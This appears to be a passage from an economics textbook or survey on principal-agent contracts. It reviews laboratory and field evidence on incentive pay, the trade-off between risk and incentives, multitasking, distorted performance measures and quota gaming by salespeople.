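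In a survey afterwards, about 57 percent of principals said they would write different contracts for the other type of agent. Several doubted that people would act rationally, a few worried about fairness, and none mentioned the agent's attitude to risk. Those who expected human agents to slack despite a good incentive had some reason to, since 5 of the 17 incentive-compatible contracts failed to prevent it. But in three of those five, the payment for a medium result was exactly 16, so slacking left the agent no worse off on average.

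### Mistakes, unfair offers and fear of refusal

Agents do not always choose the effort that pays them better, but how often they do so depends on the situation:

| | Agents who chose the better-paying effort |
|---|---|
| Keser and Willinger, 2000 experiment | About 70% |
| Flannery and Roberts, human agents | 66% |
| Hoppe and Schmitz, pay can depend on output | 86% |
| The same, with messages | 94% |
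| Hoppe and Schmitz, pay cannot depend on output | 93% |
| The same, with messages | 60% |

Messages made agents follow their own interest more closely when the contract rewarded effort, and less closely when it did not. Confusion alone would not produce this pattern. In the last row, agents gave up a guaranteed 4 to do what many of them had promised. Flannery and Roberts's results are harder to interpret. Working under one of their "fair" contracts cost the agent at most 3, or 30 cents, while working for nothing cost him 12. Agents may have wanted to reward a decent offer, or miscalculated when the two options were nearly equal.

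Some agents also refuse contracts they consider unfair. In the standard theory, the principal can keep the entire surplus, but Anderhub and colleagues argue that contracts must also satisfy an equity constraint. In the linear-exponential-normal model, such a constraint would raise the salary without changing the premium, just as a better outside option would. But fairness distorts incentives when people also object to losses, as Keser and Willinger's principals did, or when the contract cannot include a salary.

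Agents can also gain financially by refusing an offer. *Fair Offers in a Repeated Principal-Agent Relationship with Hidden Actions* studied principals who made a new offer every period. Agents turned down unequal offers in early rounds to get better ones later, and principals offered more when they kept the same partner. An agent who cares only about money could do the same, so a refusal is weaker evidence of a concern for fairness in a continuing relationship than in a single encounter.

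Generous offers may come from kindness or from fear of being refused. Flannery and Roberts describe an experiment by Hoppe and Schmitz in which sellers charged computer buyers more than human ones. Human buyers sometimes reject high prices at their own expense, so a lower price can be more profitable. *Contracting under Incomplete Information and Social Preferences* also points to fear of refusal. Principals' concern for others did little to explain their offers, but principals expected agents to care about fairness. That experiment studied agents with private information rather than hidden effort.

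Among incentive-compatible contracts in Flannery and Roberts's own experiment, principals gave human agents 11.1 more than necessary on average and computers 6.8 more. Fear of refusal cannot explain this generosity, because the agents could not refuse a contract. The principals may have been kind, or they may have thought that people needed a stronger incentive than the computer did.

### Small stakes and effort without work

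Participants in Hoppe and Schmitz's experiment earned 13.44 euros on average, including 5 euros for showing up. With sums this small, ordinary risk aversion should hardly affect behaviour. Under the contract that pays 9 or 15, an agent who works ends up with 5 or 11, while one who slacks gets 9 for sure. An agent with exponential utility would prefer the sure 9 only if he were risk-averse enough to pay over 7 euros to avoid a coin toss to win or lose 10.

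People still behaved as if they cared about risk. When the contract specified high effort but pay could not depend on output, the principal bore all the risk. A wage of 14 would have split the average surplus evenly, but the most common wage for high effort was 12. The coders found talk of risk in 39 percent of these conversations, compared with 13 percent when the two sides could share the risk. The principals may have wanted compensation for the risk or just found it a convenient argument for a lower wage.

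"Effort" in these experiments is a choice that costs money. Hoppe and Schmitz's agents clicked to choose whether to roll a die. *An experimental investigation of the ‘tenuous trade‑off’* says that agents in this literature traditionally state an effort level at a known cost, and contrasts this with an experiment in which agents added up numbers. The traditional method lets researchers calculate the agent's best reply exactly, but it leaves out boredom, pride and enjoyment. DellaVigna and Pope's workers pressed keys even without performance pay, which an agent who only loses money by working would not do.

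Researchers also cannot observe an agent working slightly less than he should if he can choose between only two levels of effort. Every contract is linear when there are only two possible results, because a straight line always passes through two points. Hoppe and Schmitz's project brings in 12 more when it succeeds, so a pay gap of 4.8 between success and failure amounts to a premium of 0.4. Any higher premium works equally well for a risk-neutral agent, provided the rest of his pay adjusts. The experiment can therefore show whether people find a premium that is high enough, but not whether they avoid one that is too high. Testing whether they do requires agents who dislike the risk they bear, and experiments that vary that risk.

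## Testing whether the premium falls as risk rises

The premium formula, α = 1/(1 + rkσ²), depends on risk aversion and the cost of effort, which outsiders can hardly measure. Its prediction about noise is easier to test. Where luck plays a larger part in output, the premium should be smaller and the salary larger. If the noise in the salesperson's monthly sales doubled from 50 to 100, the owner should cut his premium from 0.8 to 0.5 and raise his salary from 600 to 3,000 dollars. Economists have looked for this pattern by comparing contracts in lines of work where luck affects output less with those where it affects output more.

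### Contracts in firms and on farms

Most of these comparisons have not found that the premium falls as risk rises. In *The Tenuous Trade-off between Risk and Incentives*, Canice Prendergast (2002) concluded that incentives instead appear to be stronger in more uncertain work. Chowdhury and Karakostas (2019), in *An experimental investigation of the ‘tenuous trade-off’ between risk and incentives*, report that only four of the 26 studies Prendergast reviewed found the predicted negative relationship.

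Salesforces should be a good place to test this, since commissions are common and sales are easy to count. *Experimental Evidence for Agency Models of Salesforce Compensation* (Ghosh and John, 2001) describes surveys with conflicting results. One survey of 161 salesforces found no relation between uncertainty and pay. Another, of 286 companies, found a weak relation in the opposite direction from what the theory predicts. A third, of 157 individual salespeople, found the predicted relation.

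The surveys also measured uncertainty differently. In the formula, σ is the variation in output that remains when effort is held fixed. The survey of 161 salesforces asked how hard it was to forecast sales, which also depends on how much effort varies. The survey of 286 companies used the number of calls needed to close a sale, which has more to do with how productive a call is. Only the survey of individual salespeople asked how hard it was to forecast a person's sales given his effort. This was the best measure of the three, and it produced the predicted result. That is encouraging, but the 157 people surveyed worked in just four salesforces.

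### Delegation and sorting

Prendergast argues that these comparisons overlook who makes the decisions. In a settled line of work, the firm knows what its employees should do, so it can tell them and check that they do it. In an uncertain one, it leaves the decisions to employees and pays them by results so that they decide well.

The owner in the main example could tell the salesperson which customers to visit, check that he went, and pay him a flat salary. The joint surplus would then be 50, less the cost of her mistakes about customers. If she lets him choose and pays him by results, the surplus is 40 when σ is 50 and 25 when σ is 100. Suppose her mistakes would cost 5 in a familiar region where σ is 50, and 30 in a new region where σ is 100. She should give instructions in the familiar region, where the surplus is 45 rather than 40, and delegate in the new one, where it is 25 rather than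 20. The premium is then zero in the familiar region and 0.5 in the new one, so the noisier region has the higher premium, even though the formula holds wherever she delegates.

Workers also choose their jobs. Suppose one salesperson is cautious and another is bold, and the owner can place each of them in a quiet or a noisy territory. With k = 0.01, the best premiums are:

| | Quiet territory, σ = 50 | Noisy territory, σ = 100 |
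|---|---|---|
| Cautious salesperson, r = 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Bold salesperson, r = 0.0025 | 0.94 | 0.80 |

Either agent would get a lower premium in the noisy territory than in the quiet one. But if the cautious agent takes the quiet territory at a premium of 0.5 and the bold agent takes the noisy one at 0.8, an economist who compares the two wrongly concludes that noise raises the premium.

*Reference Points and the Tradeoff between Risk and Incentives* (Dohmen, Non and Stolp, 2021) cites two historical studies that correct for sorting. Daniel Ackerberg and Maristella Botticini studied farm contracts in medieval Tuscany, where cautious farmers preferred safer crops. After allowing for that preference, they found weaker incentives where the risk of crop failure was high. Eric Hilt found the same pattern in American whaling, where cautious sailors preferred safer voyages. These studies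 suggest that sorting hides a real trade-off between risk and incentives, at least in some occupations.

### The dispute over executives

Executive pay provides the best-known field evidence for the prediction. In 1999, Rajesh Aggarwal and Andrew Samwick compared executives at large American companies and found that pay depended much less on shareholders' gains where those gains varied more. Executives at the least volatile companies received roughly ten times as large a share of each extra dollar of shareholders' gains as those at the most volatile ones.

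John Core and Wayne Guay objected that this result reflects company size, because Aggarwal and Samwick measured volatility in dollars. If one company is worth ten times as much as another and their shares move by the same percentage, the larger company's dollar value has a hundred times the variance. Its chief executive also tends to own a smaller fraction of the company, because the same fraction costs ten times as much. High volatility in dollars would therefore accompany a low premium even if nobody minded risk. Core and Guay found that incentives rose with risk once they allowed for size.

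The formula measures noise in money, so Aggarwal and Samwick had a reason to do the same. But researchers cannot attribute the low premiums at large companies to risk unless they rule out the other effects of size, which is difficult to do by comparing companies.

### Principals who set the contract

An experimenter can decide who gets the noisy job, which removes both delegation and sorting. In *Revisiting the Trade-off Between Risk and Incentives* (Corgnet and Hernán-González, 2019), principals set the pay of agents who did real work in the laboratory. When output was a noisier measure of effort, the principals raised the salary and lowered the premium, as the theory predicts. They cut the premium by only 8.1 percent, according to *Against the Odds!* (Corgnet, Hernan-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023).

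Chowdhury and Karakostas ran a similar experiment with 360 students, in which the employee chose a number from 5 to 10 as the effort level. Each unit of effort brought the employer 50 units of experimental currency, and an effort of e cost the employee e². The salary could range from 50 to 200, and the premium from 10 to 80 percent. In one treatment, luck affected only the employee's pay, so the employer bore no risk. In another, luck affected the earnings of both.

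| | No noise | Noise in employee's pay | Noise for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted premium | 40% | 27% | – |
| Average premium offered | 33% | 29% | 31% |
| Average salary offered | 69.9 | 72.8 | 78.9 |
| Average effort | 7.4 | 6.9 | 7.0 |

When only the employee faced risk, employers offered a premium 12.7 percent lower than without noise, a statistically significant difference. Chowdhury and Karakostas had predicted that it would fall by a third. The differences in salary were not significant, and neither was the fall in the premium when both sides faced risk.

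However, the prediction of a third is doubtful. Chowdhury and Karakostas estimated an average risk aversion of 0.549 from choices between lotteries and put it into the premium formula. At the predicted premium, luck typically moves an employee's pay by about 21 units, worth 42 pence. If risk aversion were 0.549 per unit, the cost of this risk would be about 122 units, or 2.45 pounds, which is implausibly large for such a small gamble.

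The minimum salary of 50 also removes a selfish employer's reason to lower the premium as risk rises. With that salary and a premium of 40 percent, an employee who works at level 10 gains an average of 150 units, or 3 pounds, compared with refusing. Noise typically moves this gain by about 63 pence, so he should still accept. Lowering the premium would therefore reduce his effort without saving the employer anything on risk. The observed cut of 12.7 percent is larger than the standard theory implies for people with ordinary risk aversion. Employers may have thought it unfair to make someone's pay depend heavily on luck, or they may have followed a rule of thumb.

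Chowdhury and Karakostas suggest that employers guessed the employee's attitude to risk from their own, so that cautious employers offered lower premiums. But in the treatment where only the employee faced risk, their estimates show that this pattern disappeared or reversed, depending on the measure of risk attitude. The pattern appeared mainly in the other two treatments.

### Working managers and a prize wheel

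Ghosh and John did not have to estimate risk aversion because they built it into the rewards. Participants earned "pesos", which bought them a chance to win a prize on a wheel. For agents, each additional peso increased the winning area by less than the one before. An agent who wants the best chance of winning should therefore avoid risk in pesos, however he feels about risk in general.

The participants in the first experiment were 50 people in an executive development programme, with over ten years of work experience on average. Half were principals, who each chose one of three pay plans for a sales representative. The representative could reject the plan, or accept it and buy either a good list of prospects or a cheaper, poor one. Buying the good list counted as high effort. Each list had either four or eight prospects, and sales varied more with eight.

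When effort was hidden, the theory predicted a plan with a high commission rate if sales varied less and one with half that rate if they varied more. Twelve of the 13 principals chose the predicted plan, and in ten of the 13 pairs the agent also responded with high effort. These results strongly support the direction of the trade-off, though the group was small. They provide little evidence about the size of the trade-off, because principals could not choose a commission rate between the two.

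The theory did badly when there was nothing to trade off. If only one list was for sale, the principal could tell whether the agent had bought it, so she should have offered a flat salary. Only one of 12 principals did. Two further experiments, one with MBA students and one with another group of managers, produced the same split:

| Pairs that behaved as predicted | MBA students | Managers, three rounds |
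|---|---|---|
| Hidden effort, risk-averse agent | 8 of 12 | 20 of 27 |
| Hidden effort, risk-neutral agent | 0 of 10 | 5 of 27 |
| Verifiable effort, risk-averse agent | 0 of 11 | 1 of 24 |

A preference for mixing salary and commission would explain much of this table, because the theory predicted a mixed plan only in the top row. It would not explain the first experiment, where principals had two mixed plans to choose from and nearly all picked the right one for the amount of noise. Each of the later experiments had only one group with hidden effort and risk-averse agents, so neither could compare such pairs at two levels of noise, and the evidence for that comparison still comes from 13 pairs.

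### Agents who choose their own contract

Dohmen and colleagues tested whether agents themselves prefer weaker incentives when output is noisier by letting 194 students in Maastricht choose their own contracts. The students typed sequences of digits for five minutes to learn how fast they were. They then chose how to be paid for another five minutes, from a menu in which a higher premium came with a lower salary. Depending on the treatment, luck had no effect on their output, or could raise or lower it by up to 40 percent or up to 100 percent.

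Students who were less willing to take risks chose lower premiums, as the theory predicts. But noise did not reduce the average premium, even among students who had made risk-averse choices in every lottery task. The slowest third of workers chose higher premiums with noise than similar students did without it, while the fastest tended to choose lower ones.

Dohmen and colleagues explain this with reference points. Suppose a student hopes to leave with 15 euros. If he is slow and can expect only 12, he can reach 15 only with a high premium and good luck. If he is fast and can expect 20, bad luck could take him below 15, so he prefers a larger salary. This is the reflection effect from psychology, the tendency to avoid risk when ahead of a reference point and seek it when behind.

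A second experiment tested the explanation by telling each student that he had an even chance of receiving a fixed payment instead of the earnings from his chosen contract. The payment was small for some students and large for others. Students who had just missed a small payment chose lower premiums when output was noisy. Those who had just missed a large one tended to choose higher premiums, but this difference was not statistically significant. The standard prediction therefore seems to hold for people who expect to do better than their reference point. Staff who are paid less than they feel they should earn may want more risk.

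### The lowest salary an agent will accept

Corgnet and colleagues (2023) removed the principal and the work from the experiment. They asked 237 participants for the lowest salary they would accept, at a given premium and amount of noise, instead of a sure 10 euros. The computer chose the effort that paid best.

With a premium of 0.7, for example, the effort was 14. After the cost of that effort, the participant received the salary plus either 2.80 or 7.00 euros, with equal odds. A risk-neutral person would need a salary of 5.10 euros. With a larger shock, the amounts were 2.10 and 7.70 euros, but the average was the same, so that person would still ask for 5.10. Anyone who asked for more with the larger shock wanted payment for the additional risk.

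Each participant faced all 30 combinations of premium, shock size and odds, so people could not sort themselves into safe or risky jobs. There was no principal whose generosity, caution or guesses about the agent could affect the contract. Participants also did not differ in ability and could not work harder to make up for bad luck.

Participants asked for a higher salary with the larger shock in 50 percent of the comparisons, the same salary in 31 percent and a lower one in 20 percent. On average, the larger shock raised the required salary at every premium and at all odds.

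This is evidence about the cost of noise, not about the premium a principal would choose, but the formula connects the two. With equal odds and the average risk aversion that Corgnet and colleagues estimated, going from the smaller shock to the larger one adds about 51 cents to the cost of risk at a premium of 0.7, but only 11 cents at 0.3. The best premium would be 1 without noise, about 0.85 with the smaller shock and about 0.77 with the larger one. These falls of 15 and 23 percent are somewhat larger than those in the experiments where people set the premium.

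An owner who cuts the premium too little when noise rises can lose a substantial share of the joint surplus. If the noise in the salesperson's output doubles and she cuts his premium by only a tenth, to 0.72, the joint surplus is about 20, compared with 25 at the optimal premium.

### Why people who like a gamble may still charge for more risk

Corgnet and colleagues call a participant risk-seeking if, with the smaller shock, he accepted a lower salary than a risk-neutral person would. According to standard theory, someone who likes risk should accept an even lower salary when the shock grows. Instead, these participants asked for a higher salary in 60 percent of the comparisons.

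Rank-dependent utility can explain this. In this theory, people give the best outcome a weight that can differ from its probability, and they usually give a rare piece of good luck too much. They may still value each extra dollar less than the one before. Suppose that luck costs the salesperson a certain sum in nine months out of ten and brings him nine times that sum in the tenth. On average he neither gains nor loses. If his risk aversion is still 0.01, but he treats the one chance in ten as if it were 15 percent, the gamble is worth this much to him:

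| Sum lost in a usual month, in dollars | 200 | 400 | 600 | 800 | 1,000 | 1,200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the gamble to him, in dollars | 76 | 107 | 101 | 62 | −4 | −93 |

When the sums are small, the agent responds mostly to his exaggerated sense of the chance of a windfall. As the sums grow, the falling value of extra dollars matters more. With a usual loss of 600 dollars, he would give up 101 dollars of salary to take the gamble. With a usual loss of 800 dollars, he would give up only 62, so the owner has to raise his salary by 39 dollars. The trade-off between risk and incentives can therefore exist even for an agent who is not risk-averse overall.

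Rank-dependent utility fitted the choices of 68 percent of the participants best. The figure of 60 percent for risk-seeking participants probably overstates the effect. Someone who mistakenly names too low a salary for the smaller shock will look risk-seeking, and is likely to name a higher one for the larger shock just by not repeating the mistake. The group averages are better evidence, since random mistakes mostly cancel out. With a premium of 0.3, a small shock and fairly rare good luck, participants as a group asked for less than a risk-neutral person would, yet they still asked for more when the shock grew.

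The same psychology can also remove the trade-off. González-Jiménez (2024) shows that when an agent misjudges probabilities, a contract that adds risk can make him work harder without costing the principal more on average. On the left side of the table, for example, the gamble becomes more attractive to the salesperson when the usual loss rises from 200 to 400 dollars, so he accepts a lower salary. To decide which way to move the premium, an owner would therefore need to know the size of the risk and the probability of the good outcome, as well as how the agent weights probabilities.

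### Effort when luck matters more

In the formula, noise reduces effort only by lowering the premium. Chowdhury and Karakostas's results fit this closely. For a given contract, noise made no difference to effort. Employees worked about 0.26 units harder for each extra unit of currency they earned per unit of effort. Noise reduced that payment by 2.1 units, which should have lowered effort by about 0.5. Average effort fell from 7.4 to 6.9, although sessions varied so much that this fall could be due to chance.

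In Corgnet and Hernán-González's experiment with real work, agents produced substantially more under noise, although their premium was lower, and principals also earned more. In the linear-exponential-normal model, noise lowers both output and principals' earnings.

One explanation they offer is loss aversion, which means that people mind falling short of a reference point more than they enjoy exceeding it by the same amount. Suppose a worker wants to take home 10 euros and is on course for 12, and each euro short of 10 matters twice as much to him as a euro above it. If luck plays no part in his pay, a task that pays 10 cents is worth 10 cents to him. If luck adds or subtracts 5 euros with equal odds, then half the time those 10 cents reduce a shortfall and count double, so the task is worth 15 cents on average. Cutting the premium by 8 percent lowers that value by only about 1 cent.

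The argument depends on whether effort means paying money or doing tiring work. When the agent pays money, as in Chowdhury and Karakostas's experiment, the payment also counts double whenever he falls short, so noise doesn't change his best choice. When the work is tiring, the fatigue is the same whether he is lucky or not. This would explain why Corgnet and colleagues find higher effort under noise in several experiments with real work, while Chowdhury and Karakostas do not in theirs. Corgnet and Hernán-González show that some utility functions other than the exponential can also account for their result, so loss aversion is not the only possible cause.

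Noise can also weaken the response to a premium if harder work brings more risk. *The Impact of Risk Aversion and Stress on the Incentive Effect* reports an experiment in which performance pay was less effective for more risk-averse people. About 16.5 percent of participants did no better under it, and more risk-averse people reported more stress. The premium formula leaves out the link between effort and risk because it assumes that luck is added to output. If luck instead multiplies what the agent produces, as when a salesperson's extra visits all depend on the same uncertain market, he can reduce his risk by working less.

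## Checking the contract in real workplaces

An employer who raises a commission and sees sales go up has learned that her staff respond to money, but not that the new commission is better than the old one. Field studies can test whether effort responds to incentive pay, or whether a contract is close to the best one available. The evidence that effort responds is strong, but evidence on how good actual contracts are is much scarcer and relies more heavily on assumptions.

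### Windscreens and trees

In 1994 and 1995, Safelite Glass, the largest installer of car windscreens in the United States, moved its fitters from hourly wages to piece rates. In *Performance Pay at Safelite Auto Glass (A)*, Hall, Lazear and Madigan quote the chief executive, John Barlow, who worried that fitters on hourly wages were installing two and a half windscreens in an eight-hour day, although each took about an hour to fit, not counting travel.

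The new plan paid about 20 dollars per windscreen. It also guaranteed about 11 dollars an hour, so a fitter whose piece-rate earnings for the week came to less than that received the guarantee instead. Lazear (1996), in *Performance Pay and Productivity*, used records on 3,707 fitters over 19 months. After he allowed for the month and year, output per fitter was about 43 percent higher under piece rates. When he compared each fitter only with himself, the gain was about 22 percent. (The working paper gives these figures as 36 and 20 percent, but they are differences in logarithms. The published version, Lazear (2000), puts the total at 44 percent.)

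About half of Safelite's gain came from the same fitters producing more. *Personnel Economics* (Lazear and Shaw, 2007) attributes the other half to changes in who worked there. More fitters left each month than before, except among the most productive. New recruits installed 3.00 windscreens a day, nearly as many as the 3.17 installed by more experienced colleagues. Part of the total gain may also reflect the order in which Safelite switched its fitters to the new plan. Only the gain from fitters working harder is evidence about how an agent responds to a premium.

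Even the 22 percent is an imperfect estimate of that response. The company did not choose at random who would switch first, and its new managers were making other changes. Many fitters also earned so little from piece rates that they received the guarantee. For them, one more windscreen often brought no extra pay, so the average gain includes fitters whose incentive to work faster had barely increased.

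Lazear also explains the gain without hidden effort. Safelite's computers recorded every installation, so managers could set a minimum output and dismiss anyone who kept missing it. If all fitters were alike, an hourly wage with the right minimum would produce efficient effort. Because fitters differ, any single minimum is too high for the slowest and too low for the fastest, who gain nothing by exceeding it. Piece rates let each fitter choose his own pace.

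Shearer's *Piece Rates, Fixed Wages and Incentives* (2004) used an experiment at a tree-planting company in British Columbia to remove the problem of selection. The company normally pays planters only for the trees they plant. Shearer randomly assigned nine planters to work some days for a piece rate and an equal number for a fixed wage, on similar ground. The planters did not know they were part of an experiment.

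| | Fixed wage | Piece rate |
|---|---|---|
| Trees per day | 1,037 | 1,256 |
| Earnings per day, in Canadian dollars | 217 | 231 |
| Labour cost per tree, in cents | 21.4 | 18.6 |

Output was about 20 percent higher under piece rates. All nine planters planted more, by between 15 and 407 trees a day. Shearer warns against reading too much into the similarity to Safelite, since the jobs, technologies and labour markets have little in common. The gain may be slightly smaller over longer periods. *Fixed Wages, Piece Rates, and Intertemporal Productivity* reports that planters on piece rates slow down by 3 to 5 percent over consecutive working days, while those on fixed wages do not.

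The planters still planted more than a thousand trees a day for a fixed wage. Shearer thinks they wanted to keep a job that normally paid well. He estimates that a permanent fixed wage of about 200 dollars would have been enough to get the same effort as the 217 dollars the company paid. At that wage, each tree would have cost only 2.7 percent more than under piece rates. The difference in cost is much smaller than the difference in output because planters who work less hard will accept lower pay.

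### Calculating a better contract

To find out whether a contract is close to the best one, a researcher has to estimate workers' cost of effort and then calculate what the employer would earn under other contracts. In many such studies, researchers infer this cost by assuming that the employer has already chosen the most profitable contract, so they cannot test whether that choice was right.

*The Response to Incentives and Contractual Efficiency* (Paarsch and Shearer, 2007) avoided this assumption by using another experiment with tree planters. The company divided three blocks of land in half and raised the piece rate by roughly 8 to 20 percent on one half of each. A 10 percent higher rate led the 21 planters to plant about 4 percent more trees.

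Someone relying on the company's ordinary records would have concluded the opposite, because planters planted around 2 percent fewer trees where the normal piece rate was 1 percent higher. This is because the company pays more per tree on steep or rocky ground, where planting is slow.

Paarsch and Shearer used the response to the higher rate to estimate the cost of effort. They then calculated the most profitable contract that pays every planter the same base wage and the same piece rate:

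| | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price the company receives per tree, in cents | 33 | 43 | 47 |
| Piece rate it pays, in cents | 18 | 23 | 23 |
| Best common piece rate, in cents | 16 | 20 | 22 |
| Base wage that goes with it, in dollars per day | 14 | 13 | 3 |
| Increase in profit from the best common contract | 0.7% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| Increase in profit from individual contracts | 13% | 14% | 16% |

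The model assumes that planters do not mind risk, so one might expect the best contract to give them the full price of each tree and charge them a daily fee. But a common fee has to be low enough for the slowest planter to accept, and the faster ones would then keep most of what they gained from the higher rate. The company does better by keeping part of the price. In the model, the best common piece rate is

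R = P × g/(g + d),

where P is the price per tree, g is the percentage by which output rises when the piece rate rises by 1 percent, and d is the fraction by which the slowest planter's output falls short of the average. If all planters were equally fast, d would be zero and the company would pass on the full price. With g at 0.37, the rates in the table imply that the slowest planter produces about 40 percent less than average.

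With individual contracts, the company could charge each planter a different fee and let him keep the full price. This would raise profit by about 14 percent and leave every planter as well off as before. If the company raised the fees until planters were only just willing to stay, profit would rise by 44 to 49 percent.

How far the planters' effort was from the optimum therefore depends on which contracts the company could have used. The same estimates imply that under the best common contract, planters would work 1 to 5 percent less than they did, while if they kept the full price of each tree, they would work 25 to 30 percent harder, which is the first-best level.

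The comparison with the best common contract is more reliable, because the piece rates it recommends are close to those the company paid. Giving planters the full price would mean roughly doubling their piece rate, far more than any increase in the experiment. The calculation assumes that planters would respond to each further percentage increase as they did to the first. It also assumes that the company's only cost per tree is the piece rate, and that charging a planter nearly 200 dollars a day would not affect how hard he works. Paarsch and Shearer acknowledge that the last assumption is a weakness. To study it, an experimenter has to change the base wage as well as the piece rate. Amouzou Agbe and Shearer did this with other tree planters in *Workers responses to piece-rate reductions and increases* (2022).

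The company has daily records of each planter's output, so a lack of information probably isn't why it doesn't offer individual contracts. Paarsch and Shearer suggest that negotiating a separate fee for each person and block would cost too much. If planters expected the company to charge fast workers a higher fee, they would also have a reason to work slowly until it had set theirs.

Individual contracts could bring large gains in other workplaces too. Hoffman and Stanton (2024), in *People, Practices, and Productivity*, survey evidence that people in the same job differ substantially and persistently in how much they produce. But an employer can also deal with these differences by choosing whom to employ. Daljord, Misra and Nair (2019) estimated that a uniform pay plan would cost one company a significant part of its profit if it had to keep its existing salespeople, but would do almost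 as well as individual plans if the company could also choose its salespeople.

Sanjog Misra and Harikesh Nair had earlier studied a large contact lens manufacturer that paid its salespeople according to quotas (Rigoglioso, 2011). They modelled each salesperson's behaviour, simulated sales under other plans, and found that the company would make more profit without quotas. The company acted on their finding and dropped quotas at the start of 2009, and revenue rose by 9 percent, or about 1 million dollars a month.

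This is good evidence for the model because the prediction came before the change. However, the company changed the plan for its whole sales force at once, so no group stayed on the old plan for comparison, and the recession also affected revenue in 2009. Misra and Nair compared several plans but did not solve for the best one, so their result implies that the old plan was some way from the optimum but does not show how far the new one is from it.

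Dropping quotas may not suit every sales force. *Do Bonuses Enhance Sales Productivity?* reports that bonuses can help weaker salespeople stay on pace to meet their annual quotas.

### When two tasks compete for time

These calculations value an extra tree or an extra sale at its price, which is a mistake if people produce more by neglecting something else. In their 1991 paper, Holmström and Milgrom study an agent with several tasks that compete for his time, some of which the principal can measure better than others. One example they give is paying teachers according to pupils' test scores. Critics expect teachers paid this way to spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking, and writing and speaking skills, because the tests do not cover them.

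Suppose the salesperson in the main example also looks after existing customers, and the owner cannot measure this service. With each additional unit of selling effort e, he provides γ units less service, and each unit of service is worth b to her. One more unit of selling is then worth 1 − γb instead of 1. He still chooses e = α/k, because only sales affect his pay. Compared with a flat wage, the two of them gain

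(1 − γb)e − ke²/2 − rα²σ²/2.

Substituting e = α/k and setting the derivative with respect to α to zero gives

α = (1 − γb)/(1 + rkσ²).

(To derive this from a model with two efforts, let q be the amount of service above or below what he would provide for a flat wage, and let the cost of effort be K(e² + 2γeq + q²)/2. With no reward for service, he chooses q = −γe. His cost is then ke²/2, with k = K(1 − γ²).)

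If γ = 0.5 and b = 1, the best premium falls from 0.8 to 0.4:

| Premium | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra sales | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 |
| Value of lost service | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| Cost of effort | 2 | 8 | 18 | 32 |
| Cost of risk | 0.5 | 2 | 4.5 | 8 |
| Joint gain over a flat wage | 7.5 | 10 | 7.5 | 0 |

An owner who ignored service and offered a premium of 0.8 would see twice as many extra sales as at 0.4, but she and the salesperson together would be no better off than with a flat wage. If each unit of selling displaced service worth 1 or more, the best premium would be zero.

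If she can measure service, even roughly, she can reward it with a premium α₂ of its own. He then provides service until one more unit costs him α₂ in effort. When an extra unit of selling displaces some of that service, the loss per unit of service is only b − α₂, because he saves the effort. The best premium on sales becomes

α = (1 − γ(b − α₂))/(1 + rkσ²).

With the same numbers, and α₂ also at its best level, the premium on sales should be 0.56 if the noise in the measure of service has a standard deviation of 100, and 0.67 if it is 50, the same as for sales. Holmström and Milgrom conclude more generally that incentives for one task become less desirable when competing tasks are harder to measure. They think this may explain much of why incentive pay is rarer than single-task models predict.

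The best premium can be zero even when sales are easy to measure. Suppose the salesperson finds selling and service equally tiring, so he cares only about his total hours, and he is happy to work 40 hours a week for a flat wage. Any premium on sales, however small, makes an hour of selling pay more than an hour of service, so he stops providing service. If customers who get no service return everything they bought, the owner earns nothing under any positive premium. Under a flat wage, the salesperson has no reason to prefer either task, so he may as well divide his week as the owner asks.

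This argument doesn't depend on risk, so it holds even for a risk-neutral agent, but it requires that he work willingly without a premium. If he would sit idle on a flat wage, the owner would earn nothing with or without a premium. Service disappears suddenly also because the two tasks are assumed to be perfect substitutes. When they are not, service declines gradually as the premium rises, as in the table.

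### Measures that reward the wrong thing

A measure can be exact and still be a poor basis for pay. Lazear and Shaw warn that a bank that pays its loan officers for each loan may end up with more defaults, some of them years later. Suppose a loan officer can look for sound borrowers, who are worth 1 each to the bank, or sign up unsound ones, who lose it 0.5 each. Both kinds add one loan to his total. If finding a sound borrowers and finding b unsound ones costs him k(a² + b²)/2, a premium of α per loan leads him to find α/k of each. The joint surplus is

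(1 − 0.5)α/k − α²/k,

which is highest at α = 0.25. If the bank could pay only for sound loans, the best premium for a risk-neutral officer would be 1. Paying 1 for every loan would bring in four times as many loans as paying 0.25. With k = 0.01, it would also turn a surplus of 6.25 into a loss of 50.

George Baker analysed this problem in a 1992 paper. As Holmström and Milgrom describe his model, the performance measure leads the agent to put his effort in the wrong places, so the best incentives are weaker than standard theory suggests. More data does not help if it measures the same wrong thing, so a bank with a perfect count of its loans would still have to keep the premium low.

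### How the two companies protected quality

Piece rates could easily have led Safelite's fitters to rush and the planters to plant badly. Both companies prevented this by penalizing workers for bad work.

A badly fitted windscreen usually breaks soon, and Safelite can tell who installed it. Lazear describes two ways to use this information. Under one, the fitter replaces the windscreen in his own time and pays for the new glass before he gets any more paid work. Under the other, the company gives the repair to a randomly chosen fitter from the same shop, who does it without pay. In a shop with ten fitters, a fitter who does a bad job has only a one in ten chance of repairing it himself. But his colleagues know whose mistake they are correcting, and they press him to improve or resign.

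The planting company has about one foreman for every ten planters. The foremen check the work, and planters have to replant bad trees at their own expense. The company has a strong reason to check, because the government or the timber firm later inspects the site and can fine it. Suppose careless planting takes two-thirds as long as careful planting, and replanting a tree takes the full time. Carelessness then saves time only if the foreman catches fewer than one bad tree in three. Shearer found no difference in quality between planters on piece rates and those on fixed wages, and Paarsch and Shearer had no quality problems in their data.

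These checks make it much more likely that the gains in output were real. They also limit how far the results apply to other jobs. Someone can inspect a planted tree the same afternoon, but a bank may need years to find out whether a loan was sound.

### Quotas and false accounts

According to Rigoglioso, salespeople at the contact-lens company gamed their quotas by moving sales or effort from one period to another, as theory predicts.

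In 1998, Paul Oyer found signs of the same behaviour across American manufacturing. Companies sold more at the end of their fiscal year, and less at the beginning, than in the middle. Seasonal demand cannot explain this, because companies end their fiscal years in different months. Prices also moved with the fiscal year, as they would if salespeople offered discounts to close deals before a deadline.

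An employer can check whether a quota has raised sales or only moved them across the deadline by adding the sales just before and after it. If sales are 10 above normal in the month before the deadline and 10 below normal in the month after, the quota has probably only moved them. If the month after is normal, people probably worked harder or won new business. She should also compare prices, since a discount that brings a sale forward by two weeks lowers profit even if total sales stay the same. Another warning sign is an unusually large number of people who finish just above the target.

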